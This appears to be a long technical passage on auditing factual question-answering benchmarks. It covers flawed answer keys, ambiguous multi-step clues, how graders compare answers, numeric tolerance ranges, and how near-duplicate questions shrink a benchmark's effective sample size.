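The audit also needed people because errors in the checks can compound. The researchers reviewed 118 of GPT-5-mini's labels, covering ten proposed answers, and agreed with 114, or 96.6%. At about 12 labels per answer, all of an answer's labels would be right only about two-thirds of the time if errors were independent. Three of the four errors were "not found" labels on checks that the correct answer did satisfy, which would make sound questions look flawed.

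Repairing a clue can create a new fault. One question describes a mosque with an interior of more than 400,000 square feet. Wikipedia's figure converts to about 248,000, while other websites give about 430,000. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues lowered the threshold to 200,000, so the clue is now true whichever source is right. But more mosques meet the lower threshold, so someone has to check again that only one fits the question. For this reason, they repeat the whole audit for every revised question.

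Chen, Yuan and colleagues found eight further problems in November 2026 while grading answers to the full BrowseComp set. They were not auditing it systematically, so eight in 1,266 is not an error rate. Seven of the eight concern spelling or wording. The other has two different correct answers, and it shows how vague clues let in rivals. It asks for an actor, using these clues:

- The actor's father was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s.
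- The actor was born in the 1950s.
- The actor went to a school that opened in the 1940s.
- The actor married between 1975 and 1985 and had two children as of 2023.

The answer key gives Rishi Kapoor, the Indian film star. The American actor Matthew Modine also fits, because he attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, which opened in 1949, and the question doesn't specify the kind of school.

More than one actor may well fit all the clues. Suppose 5,000 actors born in the 1950s have detailed public biographies. If half meet the clue about the father's birth, 60% of those meet the one about his marriage, 40% of those married in the right decade, 35% of those have two children and 15% of those went to a suitable school, about 30 actors remain. These percentages are invented, but the example shows how several broad clues can seem to identify one person when they actually fit many.

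Question writers use broad clues because exact ones are easy to search for. Replacing a date with a decade makes a question harder, but it also allows more possible answers. Chen, Yuan and colleagues blur clues when they generate training questions for their own models, then have a separate AI agent test each question. The agent tries to answer it and looks for rival answers before seeing the reference answer. The question fails if any rival remains unresolved.

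### Questions generated from databases

Some benchmark makers generate multi-step questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Nufenen Pass – is in – Lepontine Alps". A program can follow several links in a row to reach an answer and record each one. Errors in the answer keys remain common, although these records should make the keys easier to check.

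*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generated 354 questions that each describe something without naming it and then ask for a calculation about it. For example, a model has to identify the Zugspitze, a German mountain, from clues, look up its elevation and calculate how far a pendulum would drift there. Before accepting a question, the program reran the calculation and discarded the question if the result changed. It also removed questions that its own model could usually answer, a form of adversarial selection.

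Reviewers judged 268 of the questions valid, or 76%, and sorted the other 86 by fault.

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| The database was outdated or incorrect | 30 |
| The description was ambiguous or fitted more than one thing | 24 |
| The language model misstated or invented a fact | 19 |
| The question identified the wrong thing | 9 |
| The question gave a property of one step to another | 4 |

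Rerunning a calculation catches arithmetic errors but not bad inputs, since both runs use the same stored number. Of the 30 outdated or incorrect entries, 22 were in financial questions, where companies' figures change every quarter.

Other faults arose when a language model turned database links into sentences. The database recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, and the model wrote that the organism produced it. In another case, the database correctly recorded that Nufenen Pass lies in the Lepontine Alps and that the Lepontine Alps border the Uri Alps. The question left out the middle step and wrongly stated that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

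The 76% depends a good deal on judgment. Two reviewers both judged 159 items and agreed on 76.1% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.667. The paper's first author then made the final decisions. Most disagreements were about ambiguity and invented facts, and few were about outdated data.

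Older question sets did worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 items from 16 knowledge-graph question sets and judged 57% correct on average. WebQSP and CWQ, the two sets that researchers use most, were 52% and 49.3% correct. One WebQSP item asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, but its reference answer is 2005. Most of the samples had only 60 items, so the figure for a single set could easily be off by 12 points.

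CWQ extends WebQSP questions into more complex ones, so errors could compound. The two benchmarks have nearly the same error rate, which suggests that CWQ inherited most of its errors and the extra steps added few. But with samples of 100 and 300 items, the comparison could miss a ten-point difference.

FreeBaseQA had the most accurate answer key in the audit, with 98.7% correct, but most of its questions need only one step. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of them without the database. Multi-step questions can also have accurate answer keys. Zhang and colleagues generated their own multi-step set and paired each question with a database query. They accepted an item only if the query returned exactly the answers that the language model had proposed. They checked 300 of these items by hand and found that 96% were correct.

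A database query is the easiest way to check that an answer is unique, because it returns every entry that meets the conditions. But the database may be incomplete. If a second actor fits the clues but the database doesn't list their school, the query will return only one name and the item will pass.

### What a wrong final answer hides

Most benchmarks store only the final answer, so a wrong response doesn't show which step failed. If a model answers that Watts and Terry were 31 years apart, it may have used the wrong birth year for either of them or subtracted incorrectly.

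On DRBencher, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, identified what the clues described 86% of the time but gave the right final answer only 20% of the time. The final score alone would suggest that it seldom solved the clues. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the most common failure was using an approximate or wrong number for something the model had identified correctly. Errors in the calculation itself made up at most 20% of any model's failures.

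Different kinds of failure can also receive the same grade. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 wrong responses to BrowseComp-Plus questions from a model that used web search. In 33 of them, the model had found no suitable source and said so. In most of the others, it settled on an answer that met only some of the clues. BrowseComp's grading counts both as incorrect.

A wrong answer can appear to pass most checks. Zhao and colleagues examined wrong answers proposed by Gemini 3 Flash and found that the model had marked 81% of the individual checks as supported. A reviewer who confirms four of five clues and stops could likewise approve a wrong key.

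Giving a model the evidence can show which step failed. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answer their 423 questions with search, and it missed 34. When they gave it the supporting documents directly, it answered 32 of the 34 correctly, so nearly all the failures came from finding or selecting evidence. The experiment also tests the answer key, because a model that still disagrees after reading the evidence may have found an error in the key. Here, only two questions would need a closer look.

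Benchmark makers can help by storing the answer to each step along with its source. For Watts and Terry, the item would include the birth years 1817 and 1847, a source page for each, and the final answer, 30. If several strong models then gave 31, a checker could see at once which year to look up.

### When a model skips steps

A right final answer can also mislead, because a model may have reached it by a shortcut. Researchers first studied this closely with HotpotQA (2018), whose questions were meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that people could answer over 80% of its questions without seeing all the paragraphs the intended reasoning needed. For example, if a question asks which city a company's founder was born in, and only one of the paragraphs supplied mentions a birthplace, a reader can pick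 that city without learning who founded the company.

Models can now use a more powerful shortcut: remembering the answer. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested models with and without search on questions from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B.

| Model | Questions from | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
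| GPT-6.1 Sol | HotpotQA | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | BrowseComp-Plus | 52.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | HotpotQA | 27.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | BrowseComp-Plus | 5.0 | 16.3 |

HotpotQA still tests the small model's ability to search, but hardly tests the large model's. We can't tell from the closed-book scores whether GPT-6.1 Sol recalled each fact and combined them, which would be multi-step reasoning, or had seen the questions and answers in training, which is possible because HotpotQA has been public since 2018.

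Clue-based questions allow another shortcut, because some clues are unnecessary. In the 80 questions that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues adapted from BrowseComp-Plus, about 30% of the steps were confirmatory, meaning that a model could skip them and still reach the same answer.

When an unnecessary clue is false, checking it can lower a model's score. In the question about the animated film, for example, the article's author never received the medal. A model that finds the article from the other clues and stops there earns the point, while one that checks every clue may reject the right article and lose the point because somebody else received the medal.

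Benchmark makers can find unnecessary clues by removing one at a time and checking whether the answer is still unique. Chen, Yuan and colleagues do this for the questions they generate, and require that any two clues leave at least two possible answers. In their film question, *Inception* also fits if the Gary Oldman clue is removed, so a model that ignores that clue can't determine the year.

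## Accepting different phrasings and near-miss numbers

A model may answer a question correctly and still lose the point because its wording differs from the key. It may also earn the point with a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one. Both outcomes depend on how the grader compares the response with the key.

### When two answers are equivalent

A response is equivalent to the reference answer if it gives the same fact in at least as much detail as the question asks for. The same two answers can therefore be equivalent for one question but not for another.

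One SimpleQA item asks for the first and last name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The reference answer is Akiko Kumahira, so "Akiko" alone is incomplete. But SimpleQA's grading instructions accept "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, because anyone reading the question can supply the surname.

How specific a date or place must be depends on the question. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) discusses a question about when the United States added the 50th star to its flag. "1960" and "July 4, 1960" both answer it, but "1960" would be incomplete if the question asked for the day, month and year. Similarly, "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" if the question asks which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, but not if it asks for the city and state.

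This kind of equivalence works in only one direction. A full date is acceptable where a year is required, but not the reverse. A grader that compares two answers without the question can't tell which one has to be more detailed.

The question also determines how much rounding is acceptable. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers if the question asks for an exact calculation but can count as the same in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π.

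### Five ways to compare answers

Suppose a question asks who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, and the reference answer is Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar. A good grader accepts "B. R. Ambedkar", who is the same man, and rejects "Yashwant Bhimrao Ambedkar", who was his son.

**Exact match after normalisation** is the oldest of the common methods. A program puts both answers in lower case, removes punctuation and articles such as "the", and checks whether the results are identical. Here it compares "b r ambedkar" with "bhimrao ramji ambedkar" and rejects the right answer, along with the wrong answer that names his son.

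**A list of aliases** extends exact match by storing several accepted answers for each question. A response of "B. R. Ambedkar" or "Dr Ambedkar" passes only if the benchmark's makers included that form. Some benchmarks instead store a search pattern, which can match many spellings.

**Word overlap** gives partial credit. The program divides the number of words the two answers share by the length of the response to get precision and by the length of the reference answer to get recall, then takes the harmonic mean. "B. R. Ambedkar" is correct but shares only one word of three with the reference answer, so it scores 0.33. His son's name is wrong but shares two of three, so it scores 0.67.

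**A trained equivalence model** learns from pairs of answers that people have labelled as equivalent or not. Kamalloo and colleagues tested BEM, which is built on the language model BERT. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, so it can learn that people often shorten first names to initials. It could still confuse two names as similar as the father's and the son's.

**A language-model grader** receives the same three texts with written instructions. It can also use facts it learned in training, such as that Ambedkar had a son called Yashwant, which helps when the wording gives no clue. For example, one question in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues asks for a former name of Beijing, and the key has Peking. A model answered Jicheng, which is also right, but comparing the spellings could not show that.

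| Method | "B. R. Ambedkar" (right) | "Yashwant Bhimrao Ambedkar" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejected | Rejected |
| Alias list | Accepted if listed | Rejected |
| Word overlap | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Trained equivalence model | Probably accepted | Uncertain |
| Language-model grader | Very probably accepted | Probably rejected |

### What people found when they regraded responses

Until about 2023, most researchers scored question answering by exact match, and several studies checked the results by hand. One check was part of EfficientQA, a 2020 competition based on Natural Questions, with up to five reference answers per question. Three people rated each response from the best systems (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). The table shows the percentage of responses that matched the key and the percentage that the raters judged definitely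 correct.

| System | Exact match | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 |
| FB Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.44 | 39.40 |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06 | 42.23 |

Exact match understated all four scores and ranked the systems in each pair in the wrong order. The researchers then examined 50 questions for which the key had missed a definitely correct response. In 60% of them, the response meant the same as a reference answer, such as "about 930 BCE" for "around 930 BCE". In another 14%, the two differed in detail, such as when one gave a year and the other a month. The key was wrong in only 2%.

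Exact match underrated systems even more once language models began to answer in full sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. When its prompt included 64 sample questions with short answers, it scored 33.9% by exact match, the second-lowest of the 12, but 75.8% by human judgment, the highest.

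Word matching was more accurate with keys that accept more phrasings. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared word matching with human judgment for five systems. On Natural Questions, word matching understated GPT-4's score by 18.5 points and ranked the five systems in the wrong order. On TriviaQA, the order was right and no score was off by more than 4.7 points, probably because the key includes many aliases for each answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tested an older set of 444 questions whose answers are search patterns. Scoring with the patterns ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, though it still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

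The automatic graders of 2023 also accepted wrong answers. InstructGPT's answers often contained extra, invented details, which tended to mislead the graders. Over the 301 questions, BEM accepted 18 of InstructGPT's wrong answers, InstructGPT itself accepted 30 when used as a grader, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation. That conclusion is now dated because language models have become much better graders, and GPT-4's lower count was an early sign of this improvement.

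### How Google revised SimpleQA's grader

When Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they looked for responses that SimpleQA's grader graded inconsistently. They collected responses from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They then read the responses whose grades disagreed most.

The high temperature makes the grader's uncertainty easier to detect. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the grader has a 97% chance of marking a response correct. Ten grades would all agree about 74% of the time, so the uncertainty would usually go unnoticed. A temperature of 2 halves the logarithm of the odds, which lowers the 97% to 85%, and ten grades then all agree only 20% of the time. In a clear case, where the grader has a 99.99% chance of marking the response correct, the same change lowers that chance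 to 99%, and ten grades still all agree 90% of the time.

This method reveals hesitation rather than error. If the grader confidently makes the same mistake ten times, the response will look settled. Haas and colleagues found four patterns that often caused disagreement:

- The response gave the right answer with extra information or a correction to the question.
- The response gave a number close to the reference answer.
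- The response claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find.
- The response avoided the question, for example by explaining that a television series never states the number.

One question asked who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he had stayed in office until May 1950. The original instructions allowed a response only if it contained no incorrect information, so a careful grader might worry about the added date. The new instructions tell the grader to judge only the direct answer and ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the reference answer.

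This change is sensible because the grader has no reference answer for the extra claims and can't look them up. However, a model can now give the right name, invent the rest of a biography and still get full credit. That is acceptable in a test of one fact per question, but the score doesn't measure the accuracy of the rest of the answer.

Haas and colleagues also changed the rules for hedged answers, in which a model expresses doubt or offers several candidates. The table below compares the two sets of instructions on a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha.

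| Response | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right names but expresses doubt | Correct | Correct |
| Offers three possible pairs of names and doesn't choose | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Offers several pairs, then settles on the right one | Probably incorrect | Correct |
| Offers several pairs, then settles on a wrong one | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Names Malia, Sasha and Susan as the children | Incorrect | Incorrect |

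Both versions keep models from gaining by listing guesses, because an unresolved list never counts as correct. The revised version treats such a list like "I don't know", which is more lenient and arguably fairer to a model that has narrowed the answer down but can't decide. Its weakness is that the grader has to judge whether the model settled on an answer. For example, "probably Malia and Sasha, though it could be Malia and Jackie" seems to commit to the first pair, but a grader could reasonably treat it as unresolved.

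### Dates with too much or too little detail

Some SimpleQA questions ask for a month and year when the reference answer also includes the day, or ask for a full date when the reference answer gives only part of one. Haas and colleagues checked the sources and corrected these mismatches. Dates make up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers, so such mismatches can affect many items.

Suppose a question asks for the day, month and year when the Orrin Bridge opened, and the key has only 1931. The responses 4 March 1931 and 9 October 1931 both contain the reference answer and don't contradict it, so the grader would accept either, though at most one is right.

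If the key is more detailed than the question requires, the grader may reject right answers. Suppose the question asks only for the month and year, and the key is 4 March 1931. The instructions allow for extra detail in the key, so "March 1931" should pass. But "5 March 1931" has the right month and year with the wrong day, and the grader may ignore the day as extra information or treat it as a contradiction.

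### Tolerance ranges for numbers

SimpleQA originally required numerical responses to be correct to the last significant figure in the reference answer. In an example from the grader's instructions, the reference answer is 120k citations, so 115k and 124k are correct because both round to 120k, but 113k is incorrect.

One problem with this rule is that its tolerance depends on how a trainer happened to write the number. If the key is 8,282, only 8,282 is correct, but if the trainer had rounded it to 8,300, any answer that rounds to 8,300 would pass.

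Numbers that end in zeros are also ambiguous, because the zeros may or may not be significant. One item asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the key is 200. A model answered 180, which is correct if 200 has one significant figure, since 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if it has two or three. Haas and colleagues cite this response as one that confused the grader.

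One example in the original instructions, about omitted units, breaks the instructions' own rule by accepting 1.75 when the reference answer is a height of 1.73 metres. Haas and colleagues changed the accepted answer to 1.74 and stated a range of 1.72 to 1.74.

They solved this by writing a range into the reference answer of each numeric item, so the grader only has to check whether the response falls within it. They sorted 201 items into four groups.

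| Kind of number | Accepted error | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized counts and measurements, generally from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and errors in the data | No range | 16 |

For example, the key for the item about UN Volunteers is 8,282, which falls in the 1% group. One percent of 8,282 is 82.82, so the limits are 8,199.18 and 8,364.82, which round to the published limits of 8,199 and 8,365. A model's answer of 8,333, which was wrong under the old rule, is now correct.

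The allowed error jumps at the boundary between groups. A key of 9,900 allows an error of 99 either way, while a key of 10,100 allows 505. An answer that is off by 300 would therefore be marked wrong on the first item and right on the second, though the keys are almost the same size.

Percentages also work poorly for some quantities. Haas and colleagues put coordinates in the 1% group, but longitude is measured from an arbitrary line through Greenwich. A 1% margin would allow an error of about 36 kilometres either way for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, at 33.7738 degrees east, but none for a town on the Greenwich line. The published range for Lilongwe, 33.7586 to 33.8022, is less than 5 kilometres wide, so the makers evidently used their judgment instead of the percentage.

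The best ranges have a reason behind them. One item asks how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India, and the key is 1 year and 161 days, with one day's leeway. His term ran from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986, which is 1 year and 161 days, or 1 year and 162 days if the last day counts, so the range covers two ordinary ways of counting. An item in FACTS Parametric asks for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. The key is 206 °C and the accepted range is 203 to 206 °C, which looks like a spread of published values because it extends in only one direction.

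Approximate answers are still awkward to grade. Under both sets of instructions, if the key is 120k, "100k" is graded as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, because the approximate answer doesn't clearly contradict the key. A model can therefore avoid the penalty for a wrong number by adding "around".

### The exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle

One SimpleQA Verified question asks for the exact number of people who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The key is 2,111,578, and the grader accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, which is almost exactly 5% either side of the key.

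An example from Haas and colleagues supports allowing a tolerance. A model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 visitors too few, an error of 0.002%. It almost certainly knew the official figure and got two digits wrong. Marking it incorrect would give it the same score as a model that answered 500,000. The final digits also carry little information, because any count of two million people contains some errors. There is little reason to require all seven digits if the purpose is to find out what a model knows about the world.

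One argument against this range is that the question asks for an exact number, and 2,006,000 is off by more than 100,000. A user given that figure as the exact answer would be misinformed. The range also contains 211,158 whole numbers, only one of which is the official figure.

A more serious problem is that a wide range can accept the answer to a different question. If attendance in 2017 or 2019 was within 5% of the 2018 figure, a model that gave that year's figure instead would be marked correct. Year-to-year changes at a popular attraction can easily be that small. The range can also accept a rough guess. A model with only the information that the castle gets a little over two million visitors a year might answer 2.1 million and pass, while a guess of 2 million would narrowly fail.

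The arguments for tolerance are sound, but they don't justify 5%. A tolerance of 0.1%, or about 2,112 visitors, would accept the response that was off by 46 and reject the figures for most other years. The makers could also change the question to ask for the number of visitors to the nearest ten thousand, with a key of 2,110,000, so that the same explicit level of precision applies to both the answer and the grading.

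The range of accepted answers should cover differences between good sources and between reasonable ways of counting, but exclude the answer to a neighbouring question. Setting the range this way takes more work than applying a percentage, but SimpleQA Verified has only 185 items that need a decision about precision.

### Misspelled reference answers

The key itself can contain spelling mistakes. While grading answers to BrowseComp, Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that the key had "Arumah Oteh" for a person documented as Arunma Oteh, and "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. Other reference answers were incomplete. One gave a building's name as La Estrella instead of the fuller Altos de la Estrella, and another gave only the company, Parle, where a model gave both the company and the product, Parle-G.

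An exact-match grader would reject the correct spelling of both names. SimpleQA's grader is instructed to ignore typos in a name if it is clearly the same name. OpenAI wrote this rule for errors in responses, but it works equally well for errors in the key. The grader that Chen, Yuan and colleagues used has a similar rule and accepted all of these variants.

A grader that is lenient about spelling might accept the wrong person when two names differ by one letter. If the engineers Jon and Jan Tarrow, both invented, worked on the Orrin Bridge, such a grader might accept either brother. It is therefore better to correct a misspelled name in the key than to rely on the grader to overlook the error. The old spelling may still be worth keeping, because a model that reproduces an unusual mistake such as "Arumah" may have seen the benchmark's answers, or the page from which the writer copied the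 name.

### Letting the grader be unsure

Cheng and colleagues handled borderline cases differently in FACTS Parametric, adding a fourth grade, "unknown", for when the grader can't tell whether the response and the reference answer agree. They report that this improved the grader's accuracy, which was already high. This makes sense, because a grader with only three options has to guess when it is unsure, and about half of those guesses may be wrong.

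The published scores don't show how often the grader used the new "unknown" label. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of all questions correctly and 64.3% of those it attempted, so it attempted about 86.6%. It declined another 13.3%, which brings the total to almost exactly 100%, so unknown grades must be either very rare or counted as attempts. A benchmark's makers could make the label more useful by sending every unknown case to a person.

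Cheng and colleagues also have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each response three times and average the results, so a response graded "correct" twice earns two-thirds of a point. Averaging reduces the effect of random grading errors, but it doesn't correct consistent ones, such as wrongly rejecting a certain kind of answer every time.

A panel of different models can reduce that risk, provided they don't share the bias. Cheng and colleagues compared their grader with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, each grading once. Both methods ranked the tested models in the same order, so the team kept the simpler design. This is reassuring for a Google benchmark on which Google's models rank highly. The scores could still differ, though, because a grader that is slightly too generous to every model would leave the ranking unchanged.

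Published scores on the same benchmark can come from different graders. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the UK government's public implementation of both tests, uses GPT-4o by default to grade SimpleQA and GPT-4.1 to grade SimpleQA Verified, at different temperatures. When its developers ran GPT-5 Nano on SimpleQA Verified, they got an F1-score of 15.2, compared with 14.4 in the original paper. The model was graded correct on 10.8% of questions rather than 10.2%, a difference of six questions in 1,000. Chance could easily explain that, so the comparison doesn't show whether the grading differed.

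### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. These mistakes shift the overall score in opposite directions, so they can cancel out and go unnoticed. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the InstructGPT grader scored InstructGPT's full-sentence answers at 77.1%, while human judges scored them at 71.4%, a difference of 17 answers over 301 questions. But the grader had accepted 30 wrong answers, so it must also have rejected about 13 right ones. More than half of its roughly 43 mistakes cancelled out.

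To measure each mistake separately, someone has to read a sample of the responses that the grader accepted and a sample of those it rejected. Suppose a grader marks 600 of a model's 1,000 responses correct and 400 incorrect. A reviewer reads 100 from each group, and finds 2 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 5 right answers among the rejected ones. The best estimates for all 1,000 responses are:

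- Wrong answers accepted: 2% of 600, or 12
- Right answers rejected: 5% of 400, or 20
- Answers that are really right: 600 − 12 + 20 = 608

The grader therefore rejects about 20 of 608 right answers, or 3.3%, and accepts about 12 of 392 wrong ones, or 3.1%. Both figures are rough because they come from samples of 100, so the reviewer should read more responses before relying on the difference between them.

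Wei and colleagues at OpenAI checked SimpleQA's grader by reading 100 responses with each of the three grades, and they disagreed with it on two of the 300. Their test with a third trainer gives a second estimate, but only of how often the grader wrongly rejects answers. The grader rejected 15 of about 959 answers that matched the key, or 1.6%.

Grading methods make more errors on harder material. Zhao, Shi and Shi compared several methods on four collections of responses that people had labelled right or wrong. Most of the answers came from reasoning and science questions, so they included formulas, units and intervals as well as names. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched the label, averaged over the four collections.

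| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.38 |
| Math-Verify, a set of fixed rules | 65.80 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to grade | 89.37 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the collections' own instructions | 91.03 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with revised instructions and added code | 93.05 |

The added code handles comparisons that need no judgment, such as whether two numbers with units are the same, and leaves the rest to the language model. It decided 32% of the cases and never contradicted a label. Simpler generic rules, such as accepting any final answer that matched exactly, decided 502 cases but turned 15 correct verdicts into wrong ones.

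The 93% probably understates how good the best method is, because some of the labels are wrong. The researchers read 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous cases and 27 to the grader. They may have been generous, since they were judging their own system. But the two human judges in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues also disagreed with each other on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), mostly for questions that were ambiguous, asked for lists or depended on the date.

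A reviewer should therefore reach their own verdict before seeing the grader's, and a second reviewer should judge at least part of the sample. The sample should include responses from every model under comparison. A grader that is reliable on short answers may do worse on a model that gives its answer within a long paragraph, and an error rate measured on one model's responses won't show this.

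## Removing duplicate and near-duplicate questions

A benchmark with clear questions, correct reference answers and a careful grader can still give a misleading score if many of its questions test the same knowledge.

### Four kinds of repetition

| Kind | First question | Second question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | In what year did the Orrin Bridge open? | In what year did the Orrin Bridge open? | Same |
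| Paraphrase | In what year did the Orrin Bridge open? | In what year did traffic first cross the bridge at Tarnholt? | Same |
| Shared template | In what year did the Orrin Bridge open? | In what year did the Velmarsh Bridge open? | Different |
| Shared source page | In what year did the Orrin Bridge open? | Who designed the Orrin Bridge? | Different |

Exact duplicates and paraphrases give one fact extra weight. If ten questions in a 1,000-question benchmark test the same fact, that fact accounts for one percentage point of the score instead of 0.1. If the reference answer is false, the error also counts ten times.

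Questions written from the same template ask for different facts, but a model's results on them tend to be similar. For example, its training data may have included a long list of bridges with their opening dates, or hardly any. Similarly, a model that has learned a page can probably answer several questions drawn from it. Mistakes on that page can also make several answer keys wrong.

How much repetition a checker finds depends on which of these kinds they count. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), language models wrote 420 questions, and five of the models independently asked for the capital of Australia. A human annotator merged exact copies and paraphrases with the same answer, leaving 346 distinct tasks. The annotator kept questions that asked different things about the same topic, so a stricter rule would have left fewer tasks.

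### How much 119 similar questions are worth

SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded or created. One asks for the year Turbo, in Antioquia, was founded (1840), another for the year Motavita, in Boyacá, was founded (1816), and a third for the exact date Tipacoque was created (28 November 1968). Haas and colleagues suspect that many such groups of questions each came from a single writer, though OpenAI did not publish who wrote each question. A writer who has found one kind of question that models get wrong can easily produce more.

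Questions about Colombian founding dates make up about 2.75% of SimpleQA, so a model that had learned a table of those dates could gain up to 2.75 points. These questions also make the score less precise than the total number of questions suggests.

Suppose a model answers each of *n* questions correctly with probability *s*, and the results on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the number of correct answers is then:

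Var = *n* *s*(1 − *s*) + *n*(*n* − 1) ρ *s*(1 − *s*)

The first term is the variance for independent questions. The second adds the covariance of every pair. Together they equal the variance for independent questions multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, a factor that statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise score:

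*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated attempts by a language model.

A correlation of 0.3 is fairly modest. If a model gets half of the Colombian questions right, this correlation means that a correct answer to one raises the chance of a correct answer to another from 50% to 65%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 35%. With 119 questions, the design effect is 1 + 118 × 0.3 = 36.4, and the effective sample size is 119 / 36.4, or about 3.3. Adding questions about a thousand more municipalities would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 / 0.3, which is also about 3.3.

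The 119 questions still give a precise estimate of how many Colombian founding dates a model knows, but they provide about as much evidence of its general factual knowledge as three questions would.

The damage spreads to the whole benchmark. The following table assumes that SimpleQA's other 4,207 questions are independent of each other and equally difficult.

| Correlation among the 119 | Effective size of the 119 | Effective size of all 4,326 |
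|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 4,326 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 4,190 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3,266 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2,192 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1,103 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between its questions, the group roughly doubles the variance of the overall score and halves the benchmark's effective size. Deleting all but one of the 119 questions would raise the effective size from 2,192 to 4,208.

Haas and colleagues don't report a correlation for the Colombian questions, so 0.3 is an assumption. Correlations on other benchmarks vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, the grouped standard error was 1.88 times as large as the ordinary one. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. For two reading tests with several questions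 on each passage, the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.09 and 0.5.

Templates can produce much higher correlations between questions. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules for *DiagnosticIQ*. The correlation among questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so the whole set carried about as much information as 130 independent questions.

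Broad subject groups have much lower correlations. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) studied the differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 14 subjects, and found a median correlation within subjects of only 0.001. Because the groups are large, with about 860 questions per subject, even this small correlation gives a design effect of nearly 1.9.

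The Colombian questions ask for separate facts, unlike MGSM's translations, so a correlation of 0.3 may be too high for them. But even at 0.1, they would count as only about nine independent questions.

### Three steps for thinning SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues removed repeated questions from SimpleQA in three steps.

| Step | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only one question per source page | 4,326 | 3,095 | 1,231 |
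| Remove questions with similar embeddings | 3,095 | 2,871 | 224 |
| Remove questions with similar words, after manual review | 2,871 | 2,664 | 207 |

In the first step, the researchers kept only one question from each group that linked to the same web page, preferring those that leading models had answered incorrectly. This step removed nearly three times as many questions as the other two steps combined. It compares addresses rather than content, so it can miss an article that appears at two addresses. It would also leave most of the Colombian questions in place if each one links to a page about its own town.

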